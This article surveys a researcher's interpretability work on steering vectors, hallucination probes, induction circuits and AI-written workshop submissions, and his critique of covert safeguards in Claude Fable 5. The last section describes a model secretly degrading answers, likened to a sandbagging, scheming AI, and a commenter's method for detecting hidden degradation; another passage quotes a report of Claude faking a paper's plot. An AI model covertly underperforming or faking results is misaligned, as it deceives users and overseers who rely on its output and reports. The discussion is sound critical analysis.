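The team did not know why a vector computed from a few responses would also predict the effects of training. They suspected that a persona persists over many tokens, so a model that has just shown a trait is likely to keep showing it. They also asked how many dimensions the space of possible personas has. Researchers in MATS and the Fellows Program later mapped part of that space in several open models, and Anthropic reports that they found a pattern of activity linked to acting like the usual assistant.

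### Teaching a model new facts

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, the team, again with Lindsey as mentor, tested whether preventative steering also stops a model from learning what its developers want to teach, which would make the method of little use. They chose to train models on new facts, a case where the wanted and unwanted lessons are hard to separate. A true fact that a model has never seen resembles a made-up one to the model, because it would not have written either before training. Training on new facts might therefore teach it the facts, or teach it to state things it isn't sure of.

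They collected 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, rephrased each as 20 short conversations, and trained Qwen 2.5 7B on them. Its accuracy on the facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. They then strengthened each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its original level. Subtracting the vector after training cut accuracy on the facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score. Preventative steering left accuracy at 79% and MMLU unchanged.

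Preventative steering worked much better than the other method, but it still lowered performance by 14 percentage points on what the model was being trained to do. One possible reason is that the added vector makes the model more likely to state unfamiliar things during training, and this effect disappears when the vector is removed afterward.

The team also tried preventative steering on harmless data, including ordinary medical answers and text the model itself had written. The evil score stayed at zero, the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their normal levels to about zero, and MMLU barely changed. They concluded that the method was unlikely to hurt performance on clean data, "at least as measured by MMLU". But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it would not show whether, for example, a model with no measurable sycophancy had also become less willing to agree with users who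 are right.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that strongly steering a model while it writes quickly makes the text less coherent. It traced the production of personas to a few attention heads in one layer and compared steering only those heads with steering the whole residual stream. These findings are relevant to the remedy of subtracting a vector after training, but the paper did not test preventative steering.

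### Catching invented names

In September 2025 Arditi and Obeso published another paper together, on detecting hallucinations as a model writes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on entities such as names, dates and citations, because a detector can flag these as soon as they appear. Obeso led the project through MATS and ran most of the experiments. Arditi, supported by the Fellows Program, led the writing and worked on keeping the detector from changing the model's behavior. Nanda was the main supervisor.

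They had Claude search the web and label the entities in models' answers as real or made up. They then trained a linear probe on these labels, which turns a weighted sum of a token's activations into a probability that the token is part of a made-up entity. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random made-up entity above a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model's weights scored 0.90. Semantic entropy, an established method that samples several answers and checks how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. The probes also picked out wrong answers to math problems, which contain no such entities, so they may detect something more general about whether the model is right.

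Obeso and colleagues did not consider the detector ready for use. Even the best version caught only about 70% of made-up entities when allowed to flag 10% of real ones. The labels were also imperfect; a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the team made the model say "I don't know" whenever the probe's score got too high, the model was right more often on the questions it still answered. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of its correct answers.

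## What is he working on and arguing in 2026?

Arditi was a program chair of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and published research and opinion on LessWrong that year. His LessWrong profile doesn't give his current employer or position.

### A walk on a grid of words

His post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* appeared in the blog-post track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It offers a simpler explanation for a 2025 result by Park and colleagues on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights.

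Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They started at one word, repeatedly moved to a random neighbor (up, down, left or right), and gave the model only the resulting list of words, not the grid. Arditi repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on walks of 1,400 words. Accuracy, measured as the total probability the model assigned to valid next words, reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

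The model's activations also came to resemble the grid. Arditi averaged each word's layer-26 activations over the last 200 positions, then used principal component analysis to project the averages onto the two dimensions where they vary most. Words that were neighbors on the grid sat near each other in this projection. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to predict the next step. Part of their evidence was that the grid structure settled shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly.

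Arditi thinks a well-known mechanism, the induction circuit, is enough. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B the next time A appears. In the walk "apple, bird, milk, bird, apple, house, apple", "bird" followed the first "apple" and "house" followed the second, so at the third "apple" the circuit splits its prediction between them. Both are valid because every step in the walk goes to a neighbor on the grid. The model can therefore do well without using the grid's overall structure.

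The circuit needs two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it, so the position of "bird" holds a record that "apple" came before. When "apple" appears again, induction heads find the positions with that record and raise the probability of the words there.

To identify these heads, Arditi gave the model random sequences of 32 tokens, each repeated once, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how closely their attention fit each pattern. He then switched off the top-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero.

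| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

For comparison, a model that guessed evenly among the 16 words in use would score about 0.20. The circuit therefore accounts for most of the model's success, but perhaps not all of it. With the induction heads off, accuracy still rose as the walk got longer, so the model was still learning. It could have been using weaker induction heads further down the ranking, or another mechanism. A reply from May 2026, "Belief or Circuitry?", reports evidence for both explanations.

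Short walks would distinguish the explanations better than long ones. The grid allows 48 steps, and a walk of 1,400 words contains each about 29 times on average, so the model can succeed by copying alone. But after a single step from "apple" to "bird", a model that had inferred the grid could predict that "bird" can lead back to "apple", while a model using the induction rule could predict this only after that return step had appeared in the walk.

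### Where the grid comes from

If the model doesn't need the grid, Arditi's explanation for why it appears in the activations is that previous-token heads produce it by accident. These heads mix some of the previous word's representation into the current one, and in these walks the previous word is always a neighbor. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's representation is roughly the word itself plus a blend of its neighbors.

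He tested the idea without a language model. He gave each of the 16 words a random vector e of 4,096 numbers, which showed no trace of the grid, and applied one round of mixing:

new eᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbors j of word i).

The same flattening method then showed a clear grid, because mixing had made nearby words' vectors more similar. Random vectors this long are nearly at right angles, so any two words start with a cosine similarity of about 0. After mixing, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid each contain a quarter of the other's original vector, and their similarity rises to about 0.4. Two middle words on a diagonal share two neighbors and reach about 0.1. Words three or more steps apart share none of the original vectors and stay near 0.

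The real model showed signs of the same mixing. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math" when it followed "plane", and between those for "egg" and "math" when it followed "egg". Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads also disrupted the grid.

Switching off the top 32 induction heads reduced accuracy to 0.40 but left the grid visible. This is probably the best evidence against the original interpretation, because the grid can be present even when the model does the task badly, though it doesn't prove that the grid contributes nothing. Arditi cites concurrent work by Lepori and colleagues, who found that models encode such layouts but struggle to use them for spatial reasoning. He also cites a 2025 result by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt did override a word's usual meaning, so he doesn't extend his conclusion to all in-context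 learning.

He acknowledges gaps in his account of the geometry. Real attention heads transform what they copy instead of simply adding it, and the model has many layers, while his simulation has one step. Mixing alone also doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, since previous-token heads are active from the first words.

### The word "feature"

The grid is a pattern that researchers can find in a model, but the model may not use it, so it is hard to say whether it counts as a feature. Arditi discussed the "slippery notion" of a feature in another 2026 post, written with Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Amil Dravid, Thomas Fel and Dhruva Karkada. The post starts from the fact that AI researchers use the word in several senses.

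Others had made the same complaint. Lewis Smith's *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* separates three meanings. A feature can be a property of the input, such as being in English. It can be the pattern of activity a network uses to represent that property. Or it can be an item that a tool such as a sparse autoencoder produces, which researchers hope matches a pattern the network uses. The harmfulness of a request is a feature in the first sense, and the refusal direction is a candidate for the second. It is easy to move from one sense to another without evidence, but this is a mistake because a tool can produce a tidy item that plays no part in the network's computation.

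### Papers and reviews written by AI

As a program chair of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, Arditi also had to handle a rapid increase in submissions, from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. He and his fellow chairs describe reading some abstracts three times without understanding what they claimed. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee tried to measure how much of the submitted work language models had written.

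They ran every paper and review through Pangram, a commercial detector whose chief executive gave them free access. Pangram scores passages by how much they resemble a language model's writing, and they flagged passages scoring above 0.75. Over 90% of spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged. Rejected papers had the most flagged text, and papers that read as heavily AI-generated had much lower acceptance rates.

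This doesn't show that AI assistance makes research worse. The detector measures style, so it can't distinguish a careless paper from a careful one that a researcher with limited English polished with a chatbot. Reviewers may also mark papers down because the prose sounds artificial. The chairs had used Pangram to choose abstracts for closer inspection, so their procedure accounts for some of the link between high scores and early rejection. But they read every flagged paper before deciding, and they rejected 59 without review for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references.

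Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author on six. Solo papers and papers from repeat first authors both contained more flagged text than average.

The reviews may be more worrying. In 2024 nearly all of them read as human-written. By 2026 half had at least one flagged passage and 17% consisted entirely of flagged text. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human reviewers. That gap could have arisen because the two groups reviewed different papers, so Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee also looked at 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received both kinds of review. On those, the scores from AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points higher. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers who carelessly rely on AI would raise the scores of papers whose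 authors did the same.

The chairs still think AI in research is "here to stay" and useful for coding, checking arguments and editing, and they expect that some research produced without a human in the loop may be worth reading. They believe authors should know and be able to defend what they submit. They suggest that after anonymous review, venues publish the names on every submission, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. They say venues could also publish detector scores and warnings about invented references. Publishing the scores would make the detector's mistakes more damaging, a problem the proposal doesn't address.

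The chairs asked for permission to reprint high-scoring abstracts, and nearly everyone they asked declined. One commenter found this "insane" and thought reputation could no longer discourage bad work in a field with so many newcomers. Another suggested separate venues for AI-assisted safety research. A third pointed to the journal TMLR, where single-author papers had increased 13-fold in a year. TMLR now sets an annual limit for each researcher and counts a paper less toward each author's limit when it has more authors, a rule Arditi liked. It allows two papers a year to someone who always writes alone and nine to someone who always has eight co-authors.

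His shorter comments touch on the same subject. In one, he quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper and found that it was "basically faking the whole plot". In another, Arditi admitted that he hadn't predicted that people would use AI mainly through the command line, where they control a computer by typing text, though he found it obvious in retrospect. He argued that coding agents are powerful because they can operate a computer, and that text suits language models better than screenshots do.

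### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Arditi relied on such tools himself. In June 2026, he objected when Anthropic, which had funded his fellowship, limited one of them without telling users. He published *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) the day after the company released Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic's launch announcement said that requests in three sensitive areas, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), would go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic would tell the user. The system card, a longer technical document, added a fourth area, the development of frontier language models. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without the user knowing. The listed methods included steering vectors, the kind of tool Arditi had worked with since his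 first refusal project. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Before criticizing the policy, Arditi tried to make the best case for it. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban wouldn't stop people willing to break it. The company also feared speeding up rivals with weaker safeguards. Secrecy could help against people who automate the search for jailbreaks, because they need to know which attempts fail and can learn this from a visible warning but not from a slightly worse answer. But Arditi saw a problem with this last argument. If hidden safeguards resist attack better, he asked, why didn't Anthropic use them against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous?

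A commenter doubted that secrecy would stop a capable attacker. The attacker could ask hundreds of clearly forbidden questions, learn what a weakened answer looks like, and treat any similar answer as a refusal. Another commenter replied that if the full model is brilliant only some of the time, the attacker would need many more attempts, which Anthropic could notice. Judging by this exchange, secrecy makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

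Arditi's main practical objection was that users can't complain about mistakes made by a restriction they can't see. Anthropic's filters had often blocked harmless requests, and they had improved partly because users complained. The company could also widen a hidden restriction without outsiders noticing. Much safety research involves training or examining language models, which is close to the restricted area. He wrote that he had talked to many friends in the field and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, which made them reluctant to use Fable at all.

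He also worried about power, because a small group at one company had decided overnight that a normal use of AI belonged in the same category as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. If Fable really speeds up AI development, withholding that help would make it harder for other labs, academics and open-source developers to catch up.

His most general argument compared Fable to a scheming AI, one that appears helpful while secretly pursuing a different goal. Safety researchers worry that such a model might deliberately underperform. Fable would be doing something similar on Anthropic's instructions, even if nothing had gone wrong with its training. Arditi suggested that because labs have become fairly good at controlling their models, the central question may now be "whether the lab is aligned with humanity". He added that he was not accusing Anthropic of being misaligned. The comparison is imperfect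 because Anthropic disclosed the policy, though only in the system card, and a scheming model would not. But the disclosure doesn't help a user judge whether a particular answer is affected.

The post ends with a passage written by Claude Fable, which describes a refusal as honest and hidden degradation as a breach of trust. Arditi warned that the model had read news coverage of the controversy before writing it.

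Anthropic backed down almost immediately. It apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement to WIRED quoted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It would now send these requests openly to Opus 4.8, and on June 11 Arditi added a note that Anthropic had "un-silenced" the safeguards. He was one of many critics, so the reversal can't be credited to his post. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the backlash as intense. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* praised the quick change but argued that it did not fully repair trust.

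The change addressed Arditi's objection to secrecy but not his objection to withholding the capability, and Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category. One commenter noted that the visible version came with a much higher rate of false alarms. Another had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the math in a published machine-learning preprint, and said they wouldn't have known without the notice. One reader thought people might have welcomed Fable if Anthropic had presented it as early, limited access. Arditi replied that it was disappointing compared with an ordinary release but "better than nothing" compared with no release at all.
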